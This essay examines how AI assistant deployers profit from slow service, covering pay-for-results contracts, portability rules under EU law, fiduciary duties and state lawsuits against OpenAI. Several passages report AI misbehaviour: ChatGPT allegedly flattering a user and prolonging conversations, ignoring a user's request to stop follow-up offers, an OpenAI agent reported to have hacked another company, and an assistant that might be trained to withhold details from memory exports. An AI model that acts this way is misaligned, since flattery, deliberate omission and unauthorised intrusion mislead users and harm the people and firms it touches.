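Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which strong pay for measurable work draws effort away from everything else, also predicts how large the reward should be. Let B₁ be the value to the payer of a little more effort on the measured task and B₂ the value of the same amount on the unmeasured one. Suppose each extra unit of effort on the measured task reduces effort on the other by k units. If risk doesn't matter, the best reward per unit of measured effort is

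b = B₁ − k·B₂

The reward should equal the payer's direct gain, B₁, minus the loss from neglect of the other task, k·B₂. For example, suppose an extra unit of effort on closing conversations is worth $3 to the firm (B₁) and an extra unit on checking that the advice works is worth $4 (B₂). If each unit spent on closing displaces half a unit of checking (k = 0.5), the best reward is $1. If it displaces three-quarters of a unit, the best reward is zero, and the firm should pay a flat fee. Paying more strongly for results therefore makes sense only when the measured result includes most of what matters, or when pursuing it doesn't crowd out the rest.

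Governments have tried paying for results in job placement. The US Job Training Partnership Act, which ran from the early 1980s to 2000, rewarded local training centres partly for how many trainees had jobs when they left and how much those jobs paid. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, compared these measures with the results of an experiment that randomly admitted some applicants and turned others away. The short-term measures were only weakly related to how much the programme improved people's long-term prospects, and sometimes the relation was negative.

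A centre could score well by choosing people who would have found work anyway. That selection had only a small effect on efficiency, so the evidence against paying for results is weaker here than critics often assume. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that centres also chose when to report a trainee's outcome to increase their awards. They could keep an unemployed trainee enrolled for up to 90 days after training ended, in case the trainee found a job. Timing reports this way harmed the training itself. A vendor that chooses whether to judge a conversation after two hours or 72 has a similar freedom.

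The UK's Work Programme, which began in 2011, tried to avoid these problems by paying mainly for jobs that lasted. For most participants, the first job payment came after six months in work. To discourage contractors from concentrating on the easy cases, the programme paid up to about £13,700 for someone with a long history of illness, compared with about £3,800 for a young jobseeker.

Contractors still seem to have neglected the people who were harder to help. The National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending, reported in *The Work Programme* (2014) that contractors planned to spend £630 on each person in these groups, 54% less than the £1,360 they had planned when they bid for the contracts. A large fee doesn't guarantee effort if success remains unlikely. If £1,000 of extra support raises the chance of a lasting job by five percentage points, even a £13,700 fee brings in only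 £685 more on average.

AI vendors face the same calculation on a smaller scale. Suppose a difficult request would take 40 cents of computation and Fin has a 30% chance of solving it. The vendor would expect to earn 30 cents, so it would do better to pass the customer to a human immediately. But if a human reply costs the firm using Fin $5, the attempt would save that firm $1.50 on average. A higher price for difficult requests would fix this, as long as the vendor didn't decide which requests were difficult.

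Firms select easy cases too. One participant in the Intercom thread kept Fin away from important customers and from customers whose requests it could not handle. This sensibly spares those customers a useless conversation, but it also raises the success rate without improving Fin.

Nobody pays the vendor to prevent problems, either. Fin's revenue depends on how many conversations there are, how often Fin joins them and how often it succeeds (Chargebee). If a confusing checkout page causes 200 of the 500 solved problems, fixing the page would cost the vendor $198 in fees. Zendesk nevertheless advertises a tool that helps firms find and fix the causes of recurring problems. Perhaps it expects the tool to attract enough customers to make up for the lost fees, which is again the argument about later business.

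### When a quick result is the wrong one

Estate agents earn a commission only when a house sells, so they have no reason to keep it on the market, but they do have an incentive to sell too soon. Suppose extra weeks of work would bring an offer $10,000 higher, and the agent keeps 1.5% of the sale price after sharing the commission with others. The agent would earn $150 for those weeks, while the owner would gain more than $9,000.

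Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, used data on nearly 100,000 home sales in the Chicago area to compare about 3,300 sales of agents' own homes with sales of clients' homes. After adjusting for the features of each house, they found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more, or $11,100 on a $300,000 house, and stayed on the market about 9.5 days longer.

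Agents' own homes may be better in ways the data didn't record, or agents may be unusually patient sellers. But the gap was larger where agents had a greater information advantage over their clients, which supports the explanation that they were advising clients to accept low offers. The success fee removed agents' reason to delay, but clients lost money through lower sale prices, which most of them could not detect.

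The AI recruiter Jack and Jill has a similar reason to hurry. Its 10% fee earns it $8,000 if a candidate accepts an $80,000 job now. Holding out for a $90,000 job would earn it $9,000, so waiting pays the recruiter only if the chance of getting that job is better than eight in nine. A candidate with savings might accept worse odds for an extra $10,000 a year. The three-month refund gives the recruiter some reason to care about fit, but little reason to wait for better pay.

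For a dating service, the closest thing to a hire would be a lasting relationship, which takes months to recognise and which a couple could conceal to avoid the fee. A matchmaker could charge for each date instead, since a date is easy to verify. But a date is only a step towards the goal, and a bad one leads to another sale. At $25 a date, a service whose dates lead to a relationship one time in five collects $125 on average from someone who keeps trying. If its dates succeed half as often, it collects $250. Charging per date is therefore equivalent to the fee for returning users in Antler and colleagues' model.

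### Performance contracts for language models

A firm that buys text generated by a language model faces a related problem. A provider that charges by the token can secretly substitute a cheaper model and keep the savings, as Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) point out in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*. They propose that the buyer instead pay according to an automatic test of quality.

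A simple case shows how this works. Suppose a strong model costs the provider 5 cents per answer and passes the test 90% of the time, while a weak one costs 1 cent and passes 60% of the time. These numbers are invented. If the buyer pays b cents for each pass, the provider prefers the strong model only when

0.9b − 5 ≥ 0.6b − 1

which requires b to be at least 13.3 cents. The buyer then pays 12 cents per answer on average for something that costs 5. The extra 7 cents is the price of not being able to see which model produced the answer.

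Testing more answers before paying reduces that price, because a run of good answers distinguishes the models better than a single one does. If the buyer pays only when two answers in a row pass, the strong model qualifies 81% of the time and the weak one 36%. A payment of 17.8 cents per passing pair is then enough, and the average cost falls to 7.2 cents per answer.

Designing the best contract therefore resembles designing a statistical test. Saig and colleagues also consider a buyer who doesn't know what each model costs the provider. In their experiments, contracts that worked despite this uncertainty did only slightly worse than contracts based on the true costs. The reverse auction for model services instead deals with unknown costs by making providers bid.

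These contracts still depend on the test used to measure results. A provider paid by an automatic score gains from whatever raises the score, so if the test favours confident, agreeable answers, the provider will produce more of them. Paying per character of text avoids that risk because nobody has to judge quality, but it also gives the provider no incentive to produce good answers.

### Where payment for results works

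Paying for results works best when someone can verify the result, the seller is paid only after failures have had time to appear, and the payer wants the same thing as the user. Few services meet all three conditions, and the same AI agent may meet them for one request but not the next.

| What the user wants | How to verify it | When a failure would appear | Does the payer want it too? |
|---|---|---|---|
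| To get back into an account | The customer logs in | Minutes | Yes, since the firm wants the customer back |
| A refund for a damaged item | The money reaches the customer | Days | Often not, because the firm pays it |
| A working program | It passes tests the agent has not seen | Days to months | Yes, if the program's owner pays |
| A suitable job | The employee stays and would choose it again | Months | Partly, because the employer pays |

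Verification should use an event outside the conversation wherever possible. A login, a bank transfer or a test of the code is better evidence that the problem was solved than silence or a polite "thanks". For an account problem, this would take almost no extra work, because the firm already records logins.

Waiting for payment is more expensive for the vendor, which has to pay for its computation now. The longer it waits, the more its income depends on things it doesn't control. For example, an employee may leave a good job because a parent falls ill. Holmstrom's repairman carries the same risk. One compromise is to pay part of the fee early and the rest only if the result lasts. With the 99-cent fee, a firm could pay 50 cents after three days and 49 cents after a month without a repeat request. If the answer failed in the second week, the vendor would lose the 49 cents.

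The contract between the vendor and the firm is the wrong place to fix the problem with refunds and cancellations, because the customer doesn't sign it and the firm would have to ask the vendor to make the firm's refunds easier to get. To prove its good faith, a firm could let customers decide whether their requests had succeeded and publish the results for cancellations separately from those for forgotten passwords.

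## Do data portability and interoperability weaken the incentive?

A deployer can profit from slow service only while users put up with it. If leaving were easier, a slow deployer would lose customers sooner, without anyone having to define or verify a successful result.

A switching cost is whatever a user loses in money, time, data or contacts by moving to a rival. Someone who has used the same assistant for a year may have taught it their job history, writing style and children's names. The assistant also stores their old conversations and can open their email and calendar, and they have learned how to phrase requests so that it understands them. A user who expects a rival to save them $50 worth of time and fees will stay if starting again takes $80 worth of effort, but will move if an import tool cuts that to $10.

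Data portability, the ability to take data out of one service in a form another can use, makes it easier to move memory and history. It does little for someone leaving a dating app. They can copy their photos and profile to a new app in ten minutes, but the new app is useless if nobody nearby has joined it. People stay on dating apps and job boards mainly because other users are there. Interoperability would weaken that reason to stay by letting members of one app see and contact members of another. Two apps with the same pool of daters would then have to compete on price and the quality of their introductions.

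### How easier exit changes the revenue formula

In the revenue formula (p + R·s)/(s + q), easier exit raises q, the monthly chance that a user gives up. The table varies q and R, the value of later business. It keeps the $30 fee and the two services from the job-search illustration, but calls the poor service "slow" and the good one "fast".

| Later business (R) and monthly chance of giving up (q) | Slow service (s = 0.1) | Fast service (s = 0.4) |
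|---|---|---|
| R = $200, q = 0.1 | $250 | $220 |
| R = $200, q = 0.2 | $167 | $183 |
| R = $120, q = 0.2 | $140 | $130 |
| R = $0, q = 0.1 | $150 | $60 |
| R = $0, q = 0.2 | $100 | $50 |
| R = $0, q = 0.5 if slow and 0.2 if fast | $50 | $50 |

When R is $200, doubling q from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the fast service more profitable than the slow one. The two services are equally profitable at q = 0.15, where p/q is $200. Revenue falls in both columns, so even a deployer that doesn't want to delay anyone has a reason to resist portability.

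But portability also makes it easier for satisfied users to leave. Some of them come back with their next problem only because the assistant already has their data, and portability removes that reason. If portability cuts R from $200 to $120 while raising q to 0.2, the slow service is again more profitable.

If neither service gets later business, making both equally easy to leave doesn't help the fast one. The slow one still earns twice as much when q is 0.2. The fast one earns as much only if users leave the slow one much sooner, as in the last row. To do that, they would have to know which kind of service they have, and with a credence good they often can't tell.

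Portability can help users a little to compare assistants. Someone whose assistant has failed three times to repair a program can give the code and the conversation to a rival assistant and see the same afternoon whether it does better. A job seeker who tries this will wait months for a result, and any difference between the two searches may only be due to luck.

### Why a better rival may not win

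Easy switching pushes a deployer to serve users better only if a rival offers them something better. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2022) show in *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* how a poor service can keep its users even when a competitor has a better algorithm.

In their model, two platforms recommend options and learn from the results. Neither knows at first which options are good. Each chooses a bandit algorithm, a rule for when to recommend the option that looks best so far and when to try a less familiar one. Users then choose a platform, and each platform tries to attract as many users as possible.

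With a single user, competition works perfectly. If both platforms used anything worse than the best algorithm, either could win the user by adopting it. With many users, each one's data improves the service for everyone else on the same platform. A platform that has all N users keeps them as long as

U₁(N) ≥ U₂(1)

Here U₁(N) is what each user gets from the first platform when it learns from everybody, and U₂(1) is what a user who switches alone would get from the second.

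As an invented example, suppose the best possible algorithm is worth 90 to each user if everyone uses it, but 60 to someone who uses it alone. An established platform can offer a mediocre algorithm worth 65 and lose nobody, because the first person to leave would drop to 60. The users stay even though they would each get 90 if they all moved together.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that any value between those two limits, here 60 and 90, can be a stable outcome, and that users never do worse than the lower limit. The outcome depends partly on what the platforms care about besides the number of users. Concern for reputation could raise the value, and advertising revenue from certain recommendations could lower it. If one platform enters the market first, it can settle at the bottom of the range.

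Letting people take their data with them doesn't change this. Someone who switches brings only their own data, and the established platform still has everyone else's.

If the platforms pooled all their data, a large user base would no longer make up for a poor algorithm. But pooling creates a free-rider problem. Somebody has to try the unfamiliar options, many of which turn out to be bad, and each user would prefer a platform that plays it safe with them and learns from experiments on other people. Platforms competing for such users experiment too little. In an example with one safe option and one risky one, Jagadeesan and colleagues find that pooling leaves users better off than the worst outcome with separate data and worse off than the best.

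Users in this model choose a platform once and can't switch partway through, and platforms gain from having more users, not from collecting fees for more months. The model therefore explains how a poor service survives competition, but it gives platforms no reward for delaying a user's goal. It probably fits search engines better than chatbots, because language models learn a great deal from text that their own users didn't supply.

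### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes portability and interoperability duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the European Commission has designated. According to the Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), there were seven gatekeepers with 23 designated services in April 2026. Users can now download or transfer data such as their Google search history or Amazon purchases, and authorise other companies to fetch it. Rival messaging services can connect to WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger.

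None of the 23 services is a dating app or a stand-alone chatbot. LinkedIn is listed as a social network, so the duty to connect with rivals' users, which covers only messaging, does not apply to it. The Commission considered extending that duty to social networks but decided it was too early, partly because of the technical difficulty and partly because an outside study had found limited demand.

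The Commission says it will assess whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants, a category already in the Digital Markets Act. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, wanted the Commission to designate the dominant assistants immediately. Kirkwood (2026), in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*, expects the Commission to concentrate on enforcing the existing rules.

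ChatGPT received a designation on 31 August 2026, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that its search function is now subject to risk assessments and independent audits, among other requirements. These may improve the service, but they don't make it easier for users to leave.

The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, also gives people there the right to a reusable copy of the data they have provided to a company. Regulators interpret this as including records of what a person did, but not the conclusions a company drew from them. The right may therefore not cover part of an assistant's memory, such as an inference that the user is anxious about money.

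The DMA has more direct effects on assistants that run on phones. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android device. On those devices, Google's assistant, Gemini, can act inside other apps and use what is on the screen, while rival assistants mostly can't. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rivals free access to 11 Android features, which are described on the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page about AI services. Google must open most of them by August 2027 and has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

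One of the 11 features could make it much easier to switch assistants. It lets an assistant read data that other apps keep on the phone, if the user consents and those apps allow it. When any assistant can read the same calendar and shopping list, a user who changes assistants has less to move.

### Sharing Google's search data

The Commission's other order from July resembles the pooling in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model. From January 2027, Google must share anonymised data on what people search for, which results they see and what they click, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Chatbots that search the web qualify to receive this data.

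Google had already offered to share search data, but the offer excluded 90% to 100% of unique queries, and the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on search data reports no meaningful uptake. Under the order, companies will normally pay the extra cost of sharing the data plus a reasonable return, and they can't use the data to train general-purpose AI models. Each company can receive the data for at most five years, which gives it a reason to build its own search technology.

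The US court that ruled against Google in 2024 ordered a similar remedy the following year. Google must give qualified competitors some of its search index data and some of its data on how people use search. The court also banned exclusive distribution contracts, including for the Gemini app, but let Google keep paying companies such as Apple for placement.

Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants the appeals court to reverse the decision on payments. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December. Google also accuses the government of demanding measures that go beyond the existing order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

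The payments that make Google the default on people's phones may matter as much as the data. People stick with a default out of habit, and sharing data doesn't change that.

### Moving an assistant's memory

Chatbot companies have voluntarily built import tools. To use Claude's, the user gives their old assistant a prompt that asks it to list every memory it has stored about them and what it has learned from past conversations, then pastes the reply into Claude. The blogger mguhlin tried it with both ChatGPT and Gemini in *Trying Out Claude's Import Tool*. According to Tom's Guide's *You can move your ChatGPT memory to Claude in 60 seconds*, the transfer takes less than a minute. Google later announced an import tool for Gemini, and a Tom's Guide reviewer found it "surprisingly smooth" in *Google just fixed the biggest problem with leaving ChatGPT*.

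These tools exist because the company that gains the customer builds them. The company losing the customer has no reason to help, yet with Claude's method that company's assistant writes the list. A deployer could train its assistant to leave out the most useful details, and few users would remember enough of what they had told it to notice. Even the possibility is a reason for a portability rule to cover the stored data itself, not just the assistant's summary of it.

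A written summary also leaves a lot behind. The user still has to reconnect their accounts and learn what the new assistant is bad at.

### Do people switch?

There is little evidence of how far these measures change what people do. The Commission's review reports that more than 40 companies, mostly small ones, have built on the DMA's portability tools. That shows the tools work, but not how many people have switched services.

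According to the review, alternative browser companies have also reported a surge in use since choice screens began asking people which browser they want. This is better evidence of switching, but it comes from the companies themselves, and choice screens work by interrupting a habit rather than moving data.

Search shows how slowly a dominant position can erode. Google's share was still around 90% more than two years after the DMA's duties began to apply to it, according to a July 2026 University of Antwerp analysis described in PPC Land's *EU forces 90% dominant Google to share its search data*. That isn't a fair test of data sharing, because Google had shared hardly any useful data.

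Chatbot users seem to switch more readily. Tom's Guide reports that a campaign called QuitChatGPT led many people to switch, and that Claude reached the top of Apple's app store. It describes Anthropic's import tool as making the switch easier, so at least some people were willing to leave without it. But app store rankings reflect downloads, and someone who downloads Claude may keep using ChatGPT. People who join a campaign against a company have also already decided to leave, whereas someone whose assistant is slow to help them may not know that a better one exists.

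### Agents that act on other companies' platforms

An AI agent can weaken a platform's hold on its users without the platform's cooperation. A job seeker's agent could search ten job boards every morning, so no single board would gain much by withholding a good vacancy. The boards could respond by blocking the agent.

Amazon tried to do this to Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for users. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law.

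In March 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon customers' password-protected accounts. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered them with the customer's permission but "without authorization by Amazon", as Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports. On her reading, a platform can block an agent even when the customer has chosen to use it.

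The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August based on how the software works. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the passage explaining that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the help of Perplexity's tool, so Perplexity itself probably does not. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had urged that reading in a brief to the court, welcomes it in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

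This was the first federal appeals ruling on how the law applies to such agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). But the court limited its ruling to the facts of the case and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds (Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*). An agent that logs in from its deployer's own servers might not get the same protection. The ruling also doesn't oblige Amazon to make its site work for agents, so it is much weaker than a duty to interoperate.

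A similar dispute in Europe concerns WhatsApp. Meta adopted a policy that shut other companies' AI assistants out of the app, and the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025. By April 2026, the Commission was considering interim measures to let those assistants back in.

Amazon and Meta both have commercial reasons to keep rival agents out. Amazon sells advertising to brands that want shoppers to see their products, and Meta has its own assistant. These reasons don't prove that either company's stated objections are a pretext.

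Agents can also move the problem instead of solving it. Once an agent handles someone's shopping and job applications, that person is tied to the agent's deployer instead of the job boards, because the deployer has their history and connected accounts. It may also be charging them by the month.

### Privacy and security

Google has appealed both of the Commission's July orders to the EU's General Court (Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*). Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, said that people ask search engines about medical worries and close relationships, and that sharing such queries without adequate safeguards would cause "irreversible harm to user privacy" (Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*). Google also argues that users have not consented to the sharing and that Android is already open to other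 services (Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026).

The objection is serious even though Google profits from keeping the data to itself, because nobody can take back a leaked dataset. The Commission therefore requires Google to remove usernames, IP addresses and exact times, so that a recipient can't easily link one person's queries. Google must also delete queries that contain rare terms, such as full names or account numbers. Each remaining user must then belong to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. For 95% of users, the group will have at least 29,000. Independent auditors will check each recipient before it gets any data and at least once a year afterwards.

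The filtering removes some of the data rivals need most. A small search engine sees common queries often enough to learn from them, so it most needs data on rare ones, which are also the most likely to identify someone. Google's original offer protected privacy by removing nearly everything a rival could use. The Commission's version gives rivals more and accepts a risk of identification that the Commission calls insignificant. Independent attempts to identify people in the filtered data would be the best test of that claim, and the Commission can revise the order if they succeed.

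On Android, an assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps could do a lot of damage if it were malicious or badly made. The Commission therefore lets Google restrict five of the 11 features to certified assistants. The criteria must be objective, independent bodies take part in certification alongside Google, and each assessment must finish within four weeks. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that this gives Google back some of the discretion over its rivals that an earlier draft had removed. The deadline and the outside certifiers limit that discretion, but Google drafts the programme's terms, and a small developer could find them expensive to meet.

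Agents such as Comet's raise a similar worry, because a screenshot of an Amazon account can include past orders and a home address. The user has agreed to let the assistant help, but may not realise that it sends these screenshots to Perplexity.

A shared pool of daters would be harder to reconcile with privacy. A gay man in a small town may have joined a specialist app so that his colleagues on a general one wouldn't see him. The apps could share only the profiles of people who agree, but the more people refuse, the less the shared pool would reduce users' dependence on any one app.

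Exporting an assistant's memory creates risks too. The exported list may include a diagnosis or the details of a friend's divorce, and after the move two companies have it unless the user deletes the original. A thief who got into the account could use the same prompt to get a summary of the owner's life. Deployers could ask for the password again before a full export and offer to delete the old copy afterwards. Each step would take a departing user a minute at most.

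## Can a duty of loyalty bind the deployer to the user's goal?

Paying for results and making it easier to switch both change what a deployer earns from slow service. An older legal approach lets people who sell advice keep charging for it but forbids them to put their own interests ahead of the client's.

Someone under that obligation is called a fiduciary. Lawyers, doctors and trustees are the usual examples. They use their own judgement on behalf of people who often can't tell good work from bad, so they could easily profit from a client's ignorance. The duty of care requires them to make competent, informed decisions, so a lawyer who forgets a filing deadline breaches it. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the client's interests ahead of their own or anyone else's, which a lawyer fails to do when dragging out a case for the fees.

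Courts are strict about loyalty because they can't see motives. In the English case *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. The court made him hand it over, even though the child could not have obtained it. The judge reasoned that if trustees could keep such leases, few leases would be renewed for the people they served. The rule removed a trustee's reward for failing to renew, so the judge didn't need to find that this trustee had been dishonest.

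Enforcing the duty still depends on someone noticing a breach. Many dentists in the Swiss experiment recommended unnecessary fillings despite their professional duties to their patients.

### Information fiduciaries and their critics

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, suggested applying the idea to online companies. In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (Balkin, 2014), he wanted to protect privacy without violating the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US. He argued that the law already restricts what lawyers may do with their clients' secrets, so it could restrict companies in a similar position. *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (Balkin, 2015) defines an information fiduciary as someone who takes on special duties because of their relationship with another person.

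His main concern was personal data. A deployer could protect everything a job seeker tells it and still take twelve months to help them find a job when six would have been enough, so the duty would also have to cover the quality of the help.

Khan and Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a duty of loyalty to users would clash with the duty directors already owe to shareholders. If a company makes money by holding people's attention, its directors can't put users first without giving up revenue that shareholders expect. This conflict affects nearly everything an advertising company does, whereas a doctor may have a conflict only over a particular treatment. Khan and Pozen also feared that the idea would encourage "an enervating complacency" about the power of large platforms and distract from stronger regulation.

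Balkin replied to the first objection that directors' duties to shareholders don't permit them to break the law. A company has to pay the minimum wage even if its shareholders would gain from paying less, and a statute could make loyalty to users binding in the same way. This settles the legal conflict but not the commercial one, since directors would still want to interpret the duty as narrowly as they could.

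The shareholder objection is also weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, because both are public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over that balance, so users can't enforce the requirement.

A further objection concerns consent. A client normally understands and accepts the basic terms of a fiduciary relationship, whereas surveys suggest that over two-thirds of Facebook users don't know that it collects data to classify their interests (LPE Project's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*). Someone who pays $20 a month for an assistant at least knows how the deployer earns money from them. But they probably don't know which measure of success the deployer uses to choose between two versions of the assistant,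 even though the conflict of interest affects them through that choice.

### When a known flaw becomes disloyal

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, makes a narrower proposal that covers AI assistants people use over long periods, but not online platforms in general. The duties would fall on whoever controls the relevant decision, so a model provider would answer for how it trains the model, and a deployer for the assistant's personality, memory and monitoring.

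To be a fiduciary, a company must have control over someone's interests and have undertaken to act for that person, who reasonably relies on it. Control alone isn't enough, since employers have that too. Lange argues that a company can make this undertaking through design, by building an assistant that presents itself as attentive to the user and invites them to confide in it. The strength of the undertaking depends on what the company built the assistant for, how much the user discloses, and how long the relationship is meant to last. On this view, even a general assistant qualifies once someone has used it for months and given it their personal history.

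Treating a friendly manner as a promise is the most disputable step, and most terms of service disclaim any such promise. Lange answers that courts have recognised such promises even where the contract denied them.

Lange then separates failures of competence from failures of loyalty according to what the company measures:

- A signal that tracks real benefit to users, such as whether the repaired program runs, creates no conflict.
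- A satisfaction rating is an imperfect substitute for benefit, so relying on it is at first a problem of care. It becomes disloyal when the company knows the rating is misleading and leaves the fault alone because correcting it would reduce engagement.
- A measure of engagement tied to retention or revenue is a conflict of interest from the start.

Many assistants finish a task and then offer to do something else, which makes a good test case. In an amended complaint against OpenAI, Tech Justice Law (2025) describes how Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms, and how it did so and then offered a diagram. That offer seems helpful. Another plaintiff, Rita Chesterton, says she repeatedly asked ChatGPT to stop ending its answers with questions and suggestions, and that it kept doing so (NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*).

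In a hypothetical example, a deployer examines 1,000 finished tasks that ended with such an offer. In 300 of them, the user accepts. Of those users, 100 get something they wanted and the other 200 waste a few minutes each. Removing the offer would reduce return visits by 2%.

If the offers arose because raters liked them, and nobody at the company has checked whether they help, the company has failed in its duty of care. Lange holds that a company breaches this duty by not finding out what it reasonably could, even if no harm results. Once the company has the figures, keeping the offers for the sake of the 100 users they helped would be a defensible judgement, but keeping them to protect the 2% would be disloyal. If the company had trained the assistant to increase return visits, the conflict would exist before anyone counted the wasted minutes.

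Chesterton's allegation leaves no doubt about her goal, because she had said what she wanted. But a model can fail to follow an instruction through ordinary incompetence. The commercial motive is also weaker on a flat subscription than on a free plan, where extra replies can push the user towards a limit that only a paid plan lifts.

According to Lange, the company must eliminate a conflict if it can. Otherwise it must neutralise it, for example by separating the team responsible for retention from the team that decides how the assistant behaves, and by having outsiders review the training. If it can do neither, it must stop the conflicted activity. In the example, the deployer could eliminate the conflict by leaving return visits out of the decision about follow-up offers.

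The standard isn't entirely clear, though. In one passage, Lange says that loyalty forbids commercial choices that "primarily subordinate user welfare". On that reading, someone would have to show that users lost out. In another, Lange treats the conflict of interest itself as a breach, whether or not it harms anyone. On that reading, any deployer that lets retention figures influence training is already disloyal, even if its users all get quick answers. Lange also writes that companies train commercial assistants for engagement, but OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for time spent.

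Lange adds a duty of good faith, which limits the grounds on which a company may change an assistant that people already rely on. Even a change meant to correct a flaw can cause a problem. Some users like follow-up offers and may have asked for them in their settings. If a deployer removed the offers for everyone because it had decided that people should spend less time with the assistant, it would be imposing its own view of what is good for them. Letting each user turn the offers on or off in the settings would avoid this.

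### What the law reaches in late 2026

Lange's duties are a philosophical proposal, not a statute. Most US cases against chatbot companies rely on consumer protection law, which prohibits deceptive and unfair practices.

A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. A deployer that claimed to help people finish quickly while training its assistant to prolong conversations could break this rule. The rule would be harder to apply to a deployer that made no such claim.

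A practice can be unfair without a false statement, but under the federal test it must cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A deliberately slowed job search seems to meet this test because the user loses fees and wages, can't see the cause and gets nothing in return. A small harm to many people can also count as substantial. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the search could have been faster.

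At least eleven states have sued OpenAI since June 2026, starting with Florida. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) comes closest to alleging that OpenAI profits from unmet goals. According to the complaint, ChatGPT consistently replies in ways that prolong conversations, which gives OpenAI training data and draws users into more expensive subscriptions. The complaint lists features that promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use" as an unfair practice.

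Florida's main illustration is again Allan Brooks, who came to believe that he and ChatGPT had made a great mathematical discovery. ChatGPT told him he would need a paid subscription to fully work out the theory, and he bought one immediately. More conversation could not have met his goal, because the theory was nonsense. If the account is accurate, OpenAI earned money from a goal that its product had encouraged. It doesn't follow that OpenAI intended this. A former OpenAI safety researcher found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages, which could result from training on approval.

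Florida's argument also applies much better to someone who talks to ChatGPT for hours a day than to someone who uses an assistant for five minutes a week and never gets the refund they need.

Eight more states filed coordinated suits on 14 October. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The states also cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that the company was trying to increase engagement and dependency. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

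Texas followed later that month with a suit that also focuses on safety claims. It asks for a court-appointed expert to approve new models (Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). California's November suit concerns an OpenAI agent that hacked another company. Like the court in *Keech*, California wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the conduct, but the conduct has nothing to do with delay (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

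These allegations are not findings. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists Florida's case as undecided, with a request for a temporary injunction dated 28 September. Florida also wants the court to rule that OpenAI breached a duty of care to consumers (EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*), which is different from a duty of loyalty.

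State laws on companion chatbots deal with more specific dangers. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. California's, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide, requires break reminders for users the company knows are minors, and lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000. Legislators removed a clause from an earlier draft that would have required companies to take reasonable steps against encouraging more use. California's law also exempts chatbots that only do customer service, so it wouldn't help someone trying to get a refund from one. In Congress, a Senate bill introduced in October 2025 would ban AI companions for minors (Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*).

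| Rule | What a plaintiff has to show | Does it reach an assistant that is merely slow? |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practices | A misleading statement or omission | Only if the deployer misled users about it |
| Unfair practices | Substantial, unavoidable harm without enough benefit | Possibly, if someone can prove a faster service was available |
| New York and California companion laws | A missing notice, reminder or safety measure | No |
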